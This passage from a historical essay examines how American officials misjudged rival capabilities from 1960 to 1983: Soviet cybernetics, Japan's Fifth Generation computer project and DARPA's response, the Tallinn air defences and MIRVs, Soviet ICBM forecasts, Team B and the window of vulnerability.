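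Soviet officials never committed to this system. Computerised planning threatened the people whose power came from making the plans, and they delayed it with reviews and reorganisations until it stalled. Americans could read the book, the party programme and newspaper articles about "machines of communism", but not see the resistance inside the ministries. Gerovitch concludes that CIA analysts apparently mistook the scientists' enthusiasm for government policy. They inferred a national programme from what its advocates published, much as missile analysts had inferred a large force from what one factory could build.

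### From Ford's briefing to Wiesner's panel

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961 senior CIA researchers reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetics to "the shaping of society as a whole". Analysts also warned that automated Soviet factories might become productive enough to disrupt world markets.

On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led this work, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at Robert McNamara's house. He was describing a serious threat to Western society when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Officials asked him for more information anyway, and two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff. Ford wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had taken no official position. He complained that the Soviet bloc had a programme for using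 cybernetics to win the Cold War and that the United States had none.

Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy on 20 October, during the missile crisis. He wrote that by 1970 "self-teaching computers" might control whole groups of Soviet industries, and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". In November he raised the matter with the president, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' work.

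Wiesner was well placed to judge because he had led the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and regarded Wiener as his mentor. The MIT biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired his panel, which included the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and the economist Kenneth Arrow. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, also took part.

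Arrow had made up his mind before the panel was created. On 1 November 1962 he wrote to Walter Heller, the president's chief economic adviser, that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American corporations were already doing collectively. He added that the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but that nobody had worked out how to use it well.

The following February, Wiesner received a manuscript from George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, who predicted that Americans would soon worry about a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" instead of a missile gap. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research.

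Simon recalled in his memoirs that the panel had called the CIA's report "a fairy story", although a finding of real danger would have brought researchers like him all the money they could use. His account, published almost 30 years later, flatters the panel, but Arrow's letter supports the substance of it. The panel met several times in 1963 and stopped work after President Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation.

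Its scepticism did not change the CIA's reporting. In February 1964 CIA analysts wrote that architects were already drawing up plans for the Moscow centre of the national network. In 1965 they reported that the Soviet Union would link its computer centres region by region by 1967. In 1966 they counted 350 centres that "might become nodes" in the system.

The Moscow institute that was supposed to develop the system opened in 1963 with a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its first computer in 1967, the year by which the CIA had expected regional networks. The machine was slow and unreliable, and the staff had to install it in a local high school because they had no building of their own. The institute's first network linked this computer to a better one in Leningrad.

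Most of the centres that the CIA counted had only one machine, and no network connected them. The Soviet defence ministry was building a network but refused to share it with the economists. According to Gerovitch, the ministry replied that it received all the money it asked for and the economists received nothing, so if the two cooperated, neither would get any. Wiesner went to see for himself in 1964 and could find only one modern automated plant, which bottled champagne.

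### Whether the scare helped to create the internet

Gerovitch suggests that the scare drew the attention of American science officials to the way people and computers work together. He notes that ARPA, the Pentagon agency founded after Sputnik, began funding computer research generously at about the same time. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran ARPA's computing office, which later paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Licklider had attended Wiener's weekly discussions, worked part-time for Wiesner and knew Rosenblith and Miller well.

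These connections make the idea plausible, but most of the dates count against it.

| Date | ARPA's computing programme | The cybernetics scare |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Licklider publishes his ideas on interactive computing | |
| March 1961 | Kennedy asks Congress for better military command systems | |
| August 1961 | | CIA researchers report on Soviet plans |
| 1962 | Licklider takes charge of the new office | |
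| October 1962 | | Ford's briefing and Schlesinger's warning |
| 1963 | Licklider proposes linking research computers | Wiesner's panel meets |
| 1966 | ARPA approves money for a network | CIA counts 350 Soviet computer centres |

Russell's *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* (2001) traces the office to a military problem. In his March 1961 defence message, Kennedy asked for command systems that were more flexible, better protected and always under civilian authority. ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, then brought the Pentagon's computing research together and recruited Licklider, who believed commanders needed computers that responded immediately.

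Russell dates Licklider's hiring to 1961. Roland and Shiman (2002) say in *Strategic Computing*, a history of a later ARPA programme, that he created the office in 1962. Accounts usually give his first day as 1 October, two weeks before Ford's briefing. On any of these dates, ARPA chose him before the alarm reached the president. CIA researchers had written about Soviet cybernetics by then, but Gerovitch cites no evidence that their work influenced Ruina.

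ARPA also did not treat Licklider's office as the answer to a grave threat. The office's 1963 budget was about $12 million, less than 5 per cent of the agency's total. Ruina was busy with missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests, and Licklider described Ruina's attitude as "benign neglect". In 1966 Robert Taylor, then head of the office, needed only 20 minutes to persuade ARPA's director to give him $1 million for a network. According to Russell, the network would let researchers share their work and save the Pentagon from buying more large computers.

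The scare may have made some officials more willing to leave Licklider alone, but it probably did not create his programme. It may even have harmed research labelled "cybernetics", because the association with communism made the label suspect. Heinz von Foerster, a leading researcher in the field, recalled that officials "neglected" it rather than suppressing it.

### Japan's plan for reasoning machines

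Japan was an American ally and a commercial rival. In October 1981 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers distinguished the four earlier generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, simple integrated circuits, and chips that held a whole processor. The new machines were to differ mainly in what they could do.

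ICOT, the institute that ran the project, made logical inference from stored knowledge the basic function of its computers, as *Aim of the Project* explains. Its researchers used logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. If the facts list everyone's parents, and a rule defines a grandparent as a parent's parent, the computer can find anyone's grandparents without step-by-step instructions. Many such inferences can run at the same time, so ICOT also planned computers with many processors working in parallel.

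*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion and employed about 100 young engineers. It converts the sum to $417 million, at 130 yen to the dollar. At the early-1980s rate of about 240 yen to the dollar, the sum would have been nearer $225 million.

Japan had its own reasons for the project. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, described it in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) as an attempt to break the habit of copying foreign technology. Robert Cooper, who became director of DARPA (formerly ARPA) in July 1981, thought the Japanese mainly wanted machines that could translate between languages.

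*The Fifth Generation* (1983), the book McCarthy was reviewing, did the most to spread the alarm in America. In it, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan planned to dominate a new "knowledge industry" and that the American response was almost non-existent. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to Congress and recommended DARPA, which had funded his work for years, as one of the agencies that could respond. Members of Congress listened, although many computer scientists called him "chicken little".

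### How DARPA used the alarm

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted more money before the Japanese announcement. He took the job in 1979 on condition that the office's budget would grow, and by 1982 it had reached $82 million. He believed that chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress, and that talented university researchers lacked enough funds. President Reagan's increase in military spending gave him a chance to seek more money. Roland and Shiman treat Japan as a third influence on Kahn, after his general belief in computing and his sense that the technology was ready to advance.

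In September 1982 Kahn proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the amount by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on the relevant kinds of artificial intelligence. By May 1983 he had rewritten the proposal to make the Soviet Union the main rival instead of Japan, but the research he wanted to fund had changed much less.

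The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), came out that October and opened with problems on the battlefield. One example was a radar that could not cope when four approaching aircraft suddenly flew off in different directions. It wavered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and programmers at home needed several days to correct it. DARPA promised computers that could adapt to such surprises, and chose three applications to drive the research:

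- a vehicle that could drive itself
- an electronic assistant for fighter pilots
- a system to help naval commanders manage a battle

DARPA asked for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years.

Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical approach. They still used the Japanese threat in Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman, adding that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members. Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, accused the administration of indifference to Japan and urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted. Congress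 approved the programme that December.

Battista's fear came from markets that Japanese firms had already entered. He reminded Cooper of what they had done to the American car industry and said they were now invading microelectronics. American imports of computer equipment roughly tripled between 1978 and 1982, to $2.3 billion, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* (1985). Imports from Japan rose by 88 per cent in 1982 alone. But the United States still exported about $9 billion of such equipment that year and produced nearly five times as much as Japan. Congress had evidence that the American lead in trade was shrinking, but none that Japan was ahead in artificial intelligence.

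The overinvestment is hard to measure because the people who asked for the money did not believe in the gap. Kahn and Cooper would have wanted a large programme even if everyone had known how far behind Japan was. In that case Congress might have voted less money, though the Reagan build-up would probably have paid for part of the programme. The Japanese announcement better explains the speed and size of the grant than the existence of the programme. Eisenhower had spent money after Sputnik to calm a public alarm he did not share. DARPA's leaders did not share the alarm about Japan either, but they encouraged it to get money for research they wanted.

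### The industry consortium and the British programme

American computer firms also responded. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, said he "got on the horn and started screaming" when he learned of the Japanese plan, and he wrote to the presidents of computer companies. Partly as a result, William Norris of Control Data called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competing firms paid for shared research. By 1985 it had 21 members and an annual research budget of almost $70 million. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages firms could face under antitrust law for joint research.

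Fear of the Fifth Generation played a larger part in MCC than in other cooperative schemes of the time. The Pentagon had started a programme with industry to improve military chips in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement. In 1982 about 40 firms set up a separate body to fund semiconductor research at universities. Competition from Japanese chip makers would have encouraged cooperation even without the Fifth Generation project.

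Britain responded with the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey, the engineer who led the committee that proposed it. It began in 1983 with a planned budget of about £350 million over five years. The government would provide £200 million and industry the rest. *Project START*, an article in Communications of the ACM, groups Alvey with MCC and the European Community's ESPRIT programme as responses to "Japan's challenge".

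Auditors at the GAO, which investigates spending for Congress, studied the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan and found that all five governments had started major electronics programmes since 1981. The timing fits a reaction to Tokyo, but all five were also trying to protect their industries in the same fast-growing market.

### What the money bought

ICOT completed its prototype and the accompanying software in 1992. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and programs, and for greatly increasing speed through parallel processing. But the project produced no commercially successful computer and nothing close to human reasoning.

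Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was meant to do basic research for the benefit of all countries, and never to make Japanese industry more competitive. If so, many of the foreigners who felt threatened had misread it. The defence is convenient, though, since they wrote it after the commercial hopes had failed. Japanese executives made a more modest case to The New York Times, saying the project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. The higher figures presumably include people at participating companies as well as ICOT's own staff.

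DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993 but did not achieve the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though researchers at Carnegie Mellon University carried on with their own vehicles. The navy received two useful planning systems. Work on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. Software for scheduling military transport was so helpful in the 1991 Gulf War that some credited it with repaying everything the programme had spent on artificial intelligence, though Roland and Shiman do not give the calculation behind that claim.

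By the late 1980s DARPA had turned to very fast parallel computers for scientific work, and it let Strategic Computing end without any public accounting. America's lead over Japan in artificial intelligence and software had grown during the decade. Strategic Computing deserves some of the credit, as do private companies and other public programmes, but Japan's choice of approach would probably have limited its progress anyway.

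The industrial results were weaker. MCC's members spent about $300 million on it over its first eight years, but it never gave them a decisive advantage over Japan, and they began to close it in 2000. Alvey brought British universities and companies into closer contact but did not revive the country's computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese firm Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

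### Why only one alarm brought money

Wiesner's panel and the experts whom DARPA consulted in 1983 both included researchers who stood to gain from a larger budget, but the two groups answered different questions. Kennedy wanted to know how American work compared with Soviet work and what the difference meant. DARPA asked its experts how far their fields could advance in five or ten years with enough funding, and used the answers to draw up its timetable. Many of these experts already worked on DARPA grants. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon said of the agency's computing office, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves."

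No comparable panel tested the claims about Japan before Congress voted. In January 1983 the White House science office brought government agencies together to discuss supercomputers, but they disagreed too sharply to reach a consensus, according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983). The office then asked each agency what machines it owned and planned to buy.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed military uses of the new computers but did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme. Two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had worked on the country's computerised air defences, thought the military needed to understand its problems better more than it needed greater computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's most important computer, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest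 young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

Brooks instead recommended powerful small computers, which the market was already improving, and he was right about where computing was going. Companies competing to sell personal computers eventually spent far more on research than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, and Kahn had largely overlooked them in his plan.

A sceptical review was only one reason spending stayed low in 1963. Ford had a warning but no programme ready to fund, and his own agency did not officially endorse him. Kahn, by contrast, had a detailed proposal, and Cooper had a budget, allies in the Pentagon and a good sense of what Congress would fund. Even if Wiesner's panel had found the danger real, someone would still have had to design an American response and find an agency willing to run it.

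The Japanese plan was also easier to take seriously. Soviet scientists had published their hopes too, but without money or a government decision behind them. Japan had announced a schedule and then set up an institute with a budget. Americans were right to believe that the project existed, but the published plan could not show whether its approach would work.

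## Soviet forces misjudged in both directions, 1963–1983

American officials overestimated Soviet capabilities in the bomber gap, the missile gap and the cybernetics scare. Their later mistakes went in both directions. In the 1960s some analysts suspected a widespread Soviet missile defence that did not exist, while the intelligence agencies forecast far fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union built. By the late 1970s the agencies' forecasts were too high again.

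### A Soviet air defence system and American multiple warheads

In the mid-1960s American intelligence was watching the Soviet Union build two new defensive systems. The one around Moscow was clearly an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, designed to destroy warheads in flight, and analysts expected it to have 96 launchers. The other, which Americans called the Tallinn system, stretched across the north-western approaches to the country, including Leningrad. By late 1966 analysts had identified at least 22 Tallinn complexes, most with 18 launch positions.

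McNamara told President Johnson that analysts disagreed about the purpose of the Tallinn system. The layout of the sites and the type of radar suggested a defence against aircraft. But the system would have worked best against very fast, high-flying bombers like the B-70, which the United States had decided not to put into service, and it could not stop low-flying B-52s. Because of this mismatch, and because a missile defence of this type would be much cheaper than the one around Moscow, some analysts concluded that the system was meant to shoot down missiles, or at least had some ability to do so.

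They were wrong, according to Garthoff, partly because they judged Soviet air defences only against American strategic bombers. Soviet planners also had to consider the other air forces around their borders. The Tallinn radars were another reason for doubt, because they were too limited to guide a missile defence without help from much larger radars elsewhere. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004) reports that in 1968 only six of about 30 working complexes were close enough to get that help.

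McNamara acted without settling the argument. The Tallinn sites could be ready by 1967 or 1968, but Poseidon, the missile that would replace Polaris on most American submarines, could not enter service before the summer of 1970, even on an accelerated schedule. If the United States waited for proof, it might have to rely on older missiles against a working defence for two years or more. McNamara therefore planned on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have some kind of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s. As evidence that the Soviet Union had favoured defences in the past, he noted in a draft of the same memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), that it had spent heavily for a decade on air defences that about 85 per cent of American bombers could still get through.

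McNamara's main hedge was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. A defender who can stop ten warheads can stop ten single-warhead missiles, but only one missile that carries ten. MIRVs were also more certain to work than decoys, which a good radar might eventually be able to distinguish from warheads. In 1966 he proposed spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon with MIRVs, and $3.6 billion on a Minuteman force that would include 400 MIRVed missiles.

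That December, however, Richard Fryklund reported in *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace* (1966) that senior officials thought a few hundred of the older American missiles could overcome the Soviet defence and still do unacceptable damage. By 1969 an intelligence paper, *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, concluded that the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger defence than analysts now expected.

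The United States also wanted MIRVs for reasons unrelated to missile defence. In *The Origin of MIRV*, Milton Leitenberg quotes testimony from John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. Splitting each missile's payload among several warheads would cover the targets with fewer missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators in 1969 that Congress had funded MIRV research before anyone knew about the Moscow system.

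MIRVs were also politically useful to McNamara. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more ICBMs and an American ABM system, and he wanted neither. MIRVs let him offer more warheads without more launchers, and they strengthened his argument that an attacker could always overwhelm a missile defence. The military services had at first preferred one large warhead per missile, and civilians in the Pentagon had to persuade them otherwise.

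The physicist Herbert York, the Pentagon's first research director, argued in 1972 that so many separate projects were leading towards MIRV that no single decision could have stopped it. Leitenberg disagrees, because officials explicitly asked for a weapon that could hit more targets, and having the technology did not oblige them to deploy it. The dates support Leitenberg, since the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and the future Poseidon in autumn 1964, two years before McNamara's memorandum on the Tallinn system.

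In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting ABM systems, and in 1974 they agreed to a maximum of 100 ABM launchers each. The United States kept its MIRVs, which suggests that it had not wanted them only to overcome Soviet missile defenses. It had already deployed some by then, however, so this is weaker evidence of its original motives than a decision made before production. The mistake about the Tallinn system probably explains the rush to field Poseidon better than it explains MIRV itself, so any resulting overinvestment was the extra cost of moving faster.

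### Too few ICBMs

While some analysts overrated Soviet defences, the agencies underrated the Soviet ICBM force. The table compares the agencies' main forecasts with the later counts in Garthoff.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
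| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Forecasts for the next year or two were much better, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. Beyond that, analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders would order. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (Office of the Historian, 1963), the agencies judged that Moscow did not appear to be trying to match the United States in numbers. They had some evidence for this, since the Soviet Union had interrupted its ICBM programme in the summer and autumn of 1962 and seemed willing to tolerate a small and vulnerable force. They also thought that missile defence, the space programme and the civilian economy would compete for the same money and skilled people.

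The CIA history *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* states that the leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 abandoned his restraint on military spending, and that analysts failed to recognise how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. The error is still hard to excuse entirely, because the agencies went on assuming that the Soviet Union would settle for a few hundred protected missiles as a deterrent, although the United States had the same aim and was deploying more than 1,000.

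In 1965, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 514–582 launchers in fiscal 1968. McNamara raised the estimate to 600–700 in 1966 because the Soviet Union was deploying its small SS-11 missile about 20 per cent faster than its previous maximum rate. The new estimate was still low, since nearly 700 launchers were already in operation by mid-1967, as fiscal 1968 began, and the number was climbing quickly.

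McNamara did not order more missiles after the underestimate of Soviet deployment was corrected, although the Joint Chiefs wanted them. When he announced the faster Soviet deployment in December 1966, he told reporters that the United States already had as many ICBMs as the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several years later. He also had the MIRV programme under way.

The CIA's historians say that the agencies underestimated the Soviet ICBM force in the 1960s by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the previous decade. This is true of some forecasts. The midpoint of the range agreed in February 1960 for mid-1963 was about 310 launchers too high, and the midpoint of the October 1963 range for mid-1969 was about 310 too low. The earlier error was much larger in proportion, because the forecast was more than four times the real force, while the later one was about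 a third too low. The 1964 forecast was short by more than 800 launchers, a larger error than either.

The agencies had also overestimated some Soviet forces while underestimating others. In February 1960, when they were predicting hundreds of ICBMs that did not appear, they expected the Soviet Union to deploy only 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. It built 709. Garthoff blames "mirror-imaging", the assumption that a rival thinks as one's own side does. American analysts cared most about weapons that could reach the United States and treated Europe as a secondary theatre, but it was not secondary for Soviet planners, who had NATO's nuclear forces close to their borders.

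### Wohlstetter's count

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist known for his studies of bomber vulnerability at the RAND Corporation, used the errors of the 1960s to dispute the idea that American exaggeration drove the arms race. In articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he compared 51 forecasts that defence secretaries had given since 1962 with the numbers of missiles and bombers the Soviet Union later had. The low end of the forecast never exceeded the true number, the midpoint exceeded it only twice, and the high end reached it only nine times. He argued that this record did not fit the claim that inflated forecasts had been driving American purchases.

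Critics rejected Wohlstetter's conclusion. One wrote in The New York Review of Books that the history of the previous 20 years showed "quite the reverse". They disagreed partly because the critic's 20 years included the bomber and missile gaps, whereas Wohlstetter started just after the missile gap had collapsed. The declassified estimates support Wohlstetter on ICBMs for the years he chose.

However, his figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the 51 forecasts rested on the same mistaken belief about Soviet aims and so were not independent tests. The forecasts also covered only the number of weapons. Over the same period, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have MIRVs several years before it did, and in the late 1960s they raised the possibility of up to 7,000 ABM launchers.

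McNamara had bought missiles as insurance against a larger Soviet force than the agencies expected, so the United States could underestimate the Soviet Union and still buy more than it needed. Wohlstetter's argument still has followers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, describes its study of arms racing as an update of his work and that of another strategist, Colin Gray.

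### Team B

The underestimates of the 1960s made it easier to believe that the CIA was complacent. In the mid-1970s several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, complained that the agencies were playing down Soviet strength and ambitions. They proposed that independent experts see the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

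Three outside panels began work that summer. Two dealt with missile accuracy and air defence, and the third, on Soviet objectives, became famous as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, lists among the team's advisers Paul Nitze, who had been the main author of NSC 68 and had helped to write the Gaither Report.

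In the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, officials explained that they had deliberately chosen critics who already believed Soviet aims were more threatening than most analysts thought. They wanted to see whether the evidence could reasonably support that view. Nobody appointed a panel to argue that the CIA was too pessimistic. The exercise was useful, but it was a much weaker test than asking which view the evidence supported best.

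Team B reported in December 1976 that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority, not just deterrence, and might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. Some of its claims were specific enough to check.

| Team B's position | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| Soviet Union will field a mobile ABM system | It did not |
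| Possible conversion of SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | It converted none |
| High accuracy for the SS-18 and SS-19 ICBMs | They were less accurate |
| No economic limit on strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Growth in military spending had just slowed |

Team B also worried about new ways of finding American submarines without listening for them. U.S. intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union had such a method, but the team treated the lack of evidence as ominous, much as some analysts had treated the failure to find launch sites during the missile gap.

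Garthoff, a long-standing opponent of Team B's outlook, concludes that virtually all of its criticisms proved wrong, and the outcomes in the table support him on the weapons. The team did better on method. Its charge that the CIA was mirror-imaging fairly described the 1960s forecasts, in which analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would want only the deterrent that Americans thought the Soviets needed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing this and other faults. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, senators also found that some of the outsiders' technical criticisms were valid, but that the panel on objectives represented only one part of the range of opinion.

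Team B had identified a real fault, but it replaced one assumption about Soviet aims with another. It had no better evidence of what Soviet leaders intended, and its reading of their doctrine made almost any new weapon look like preparation for victory in a nuclear war. For example, it saw Soviet civil defence as part of a plan to survive and win. CIA analysts later calculated that a nuclear attack would immediately kill about 85 million Soviet citizens if they had little or no warning, and about 15 million even if the government had evacuated the cities and sheltered everyone it could.

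Sources also disagree about how much the exercise changed the official estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy says it changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small, though it encouraged military dissenters and made some of the CIA's language more cautious. The estimates did move in Team B's direction. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of the agencies' forecasts of Soviet warheads was too high. But some of the most important changes followed new evidence, such as missile tests, that the agencies would have had without the exercise.

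This record also complicates the claim in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) that a transformation of American analysis in the 1970s made assessments more reliable. Analysts paid more attention to how Soviet leaders thought, but in every year from 1974 to 1986 they expected Soviet forces to modernise faster than those forces actually did. They predicted one new heavy bomber for 1978, but it arrived in 1988.

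### The window of vulnerability

The most influential fear of the period was that a Soviet first strike could destroy the American ICBMs in their silos. MIRVs made this seem possible by letting one missile strike several targets. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs, so an attacker who aimed two warheads at each would need 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union had fewer missiles than that, but if each carried ten warheads, it would need only 211 and could hold the rest in reserve.

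The result depended heavily on accuracy. If each warhead had a 70 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two per silo would leave about 95 of the 1,054 missiles intact. At 45 per cent, about 320 would survive. The attacker's real odds were worse, because the first explosion might destroy or deflect the second warhead.

People who feared a "window of vulnerability" accepted that American submarines and many bombers would survive a Soviet attack. They argued that a president left with those forces might not dare to use them. Submarine missiles of the time were not accurate enough to destroy the remaining Soviet silos, and an attack on Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American ones. Soviet leaders might therefore behave more boldly in a crisis, even if they never fired a missile.

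The alarm began after the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missiles in the mid-1970s. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to an ICBM force that had been well behind the American one. Some intelligence analysts projected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. But in 1990 the Soviet Union had only about 10,700 strategic warheads in total, including those on submarines and bombers.

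Officials had pressed for alarming estimates on this subject before. In 1969 Laird said publicly that the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM, had a MIRV version, but CIA analysts thought its warheads could not be aimed at separate targets. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked the Director of Central Intelligence to reconsider. The agency changed its wording but kept its conclusion, and within about a year everyone accepted that the analysts had been right.

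The later overestimate owed more to technical evidence. In 1973 the agencies predicted a serious threat to Minuteman by 1982. After Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 produced better results than expected, the agencies brought the date forward to 1980 or 1981. By 1983 analysts had concluded that the missiles were less accurate than they had thought, and the agencies then moved the date back to the early 1990s. This correction came after the predicted period of greatest danger had begun.

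Accurate missiles did not necessarily make Soviet leaders bolder. The agencies had noted in 1973 that the American deterrent as a whole would survive the loss of Minuteman. In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Soviet leaders do not seem to have felt free to take risks. In 1981 their intelligence services went on unusual alert for signs of an American surprise attack.

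### The defence increases and the revision of 1983

American defence spending rose from about $116 billion in fiscal 1979 to about $253 billion in 1985. Inflation accounts for much of the increase, but defence also grew from about 4.5 per cent of national output to about 6 per cent. President Carter began the rise and President Reagan accelerated it, after campaigning against what he called a decade of neglect.

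The supposed window of vulnerability can explain only part of the increase in defence spending. Long-range nuclear forces took roughly a tenth of the defence budget, and most of the new money went to ships, aircraft, pay and other conventional needs. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the hostage crisis in Iran had also made higher spending popular. Team B contributed more through press leaks and the people associated with it than through its secret report. Several critics of the CIA helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a larger defence effort, and Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff.

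The MX missile shows most clearly how little the programme depended on the original argument. Carter proposed moving 200 of these large ten-warhead ICBMs among thousands of shelters so that Soviet planners could not tell where to aim. Reagan cancelled the shelters. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, pointed out that submarines and bombers could compensate for vulnerable silos, then recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, where they would be no safer than Minuteman. Leitenberg attributes the recommendation to politics, because Carter and Reagan had both insisted the missile was necessary, and to the armed services' wish for a weapon that could destroy Soviet silos. Congress eventually paid for 50 missiles.

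In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in both administrations cited other estimates to support the wider build-up. These put the growth in Soviet defence spending since 1976 at 4 or 5 per cent a year, while American spending lagged. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet spending had grown by an average of only about 2 per cent a year, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Over six years, the total therefore rose by about 13 per cent, rather than the 27 to 34 per cent implied by the earlier estimates.

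The agency reported the finding to Congress in 1983. It weakened the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling away, but it did not show that Soviet forces were small, because a country that buys the same large number of weapons every year still adds to its arsenal. The revision also could not show how much less the United States would have spent had the finding come earlier, since nobody had set the American budget by a formula based on Soviet growth.

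According to Garthoff, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his colleagues then stopped mentioning the "spending gap". They did not propose a smaller build-up. Defence budgets kept growing for two years, until Congress stopped the growth in 1985, mainly because it was worried about the federal deficit.

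## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the cases in order. "Too high" means that Americans credited the rival with more than it had.

| Case | What Americans saw | Error | Who publicised it | What the money bought | When the error came to light | Did spending then fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Surveys showing little uranium | Too low | President Truman | Part of the build-up urged in NSC 68 | September 1949 | No |
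| Bomber gap | Ten Bisons over Moscow | Too high | Air Force, Senator Symington | Faster B-52 production | 1956–58 | Production goal cut, deliveries until 1962 |
| Sputnik | Two satellites | Right about rockets, too high about missiles | Press, Democratic senators | Missiles, science education, NASA | 1961 | No |
| Missile gap | Missile tests, but almost no launch sites | Too high | Symington, Kennedy | Minuteman and Polaris | September 1961 | No |
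| Race to the Moon | Gagarin's flight | Right about rockets, too early about a Soviet landing programme | Kennedy, NASA | Apollo | About 1967 | Yes, mainly for other reasons |
| Soviet cybernetics | A book and a party programme | Too high | CIA analysts, inside government | Almost nothing | 1962–63 | Nothing to cut |
| Fifth Generation | A published Japanese plan | Too high | Feigenbaum, DARPA | Strategic Computing, MCC | DARPA's leaders knew by 1983 | Not for this reason |
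| Tallinn system | Air-defence sites | Too high | Mainly officials | Earlier Poseidon missiles with MIRVs | Late 1960s | No |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1960s | Silos under construction | Too low | Wohlstetter, afterwards | No extra launchers | From 1966 | Does not apply |
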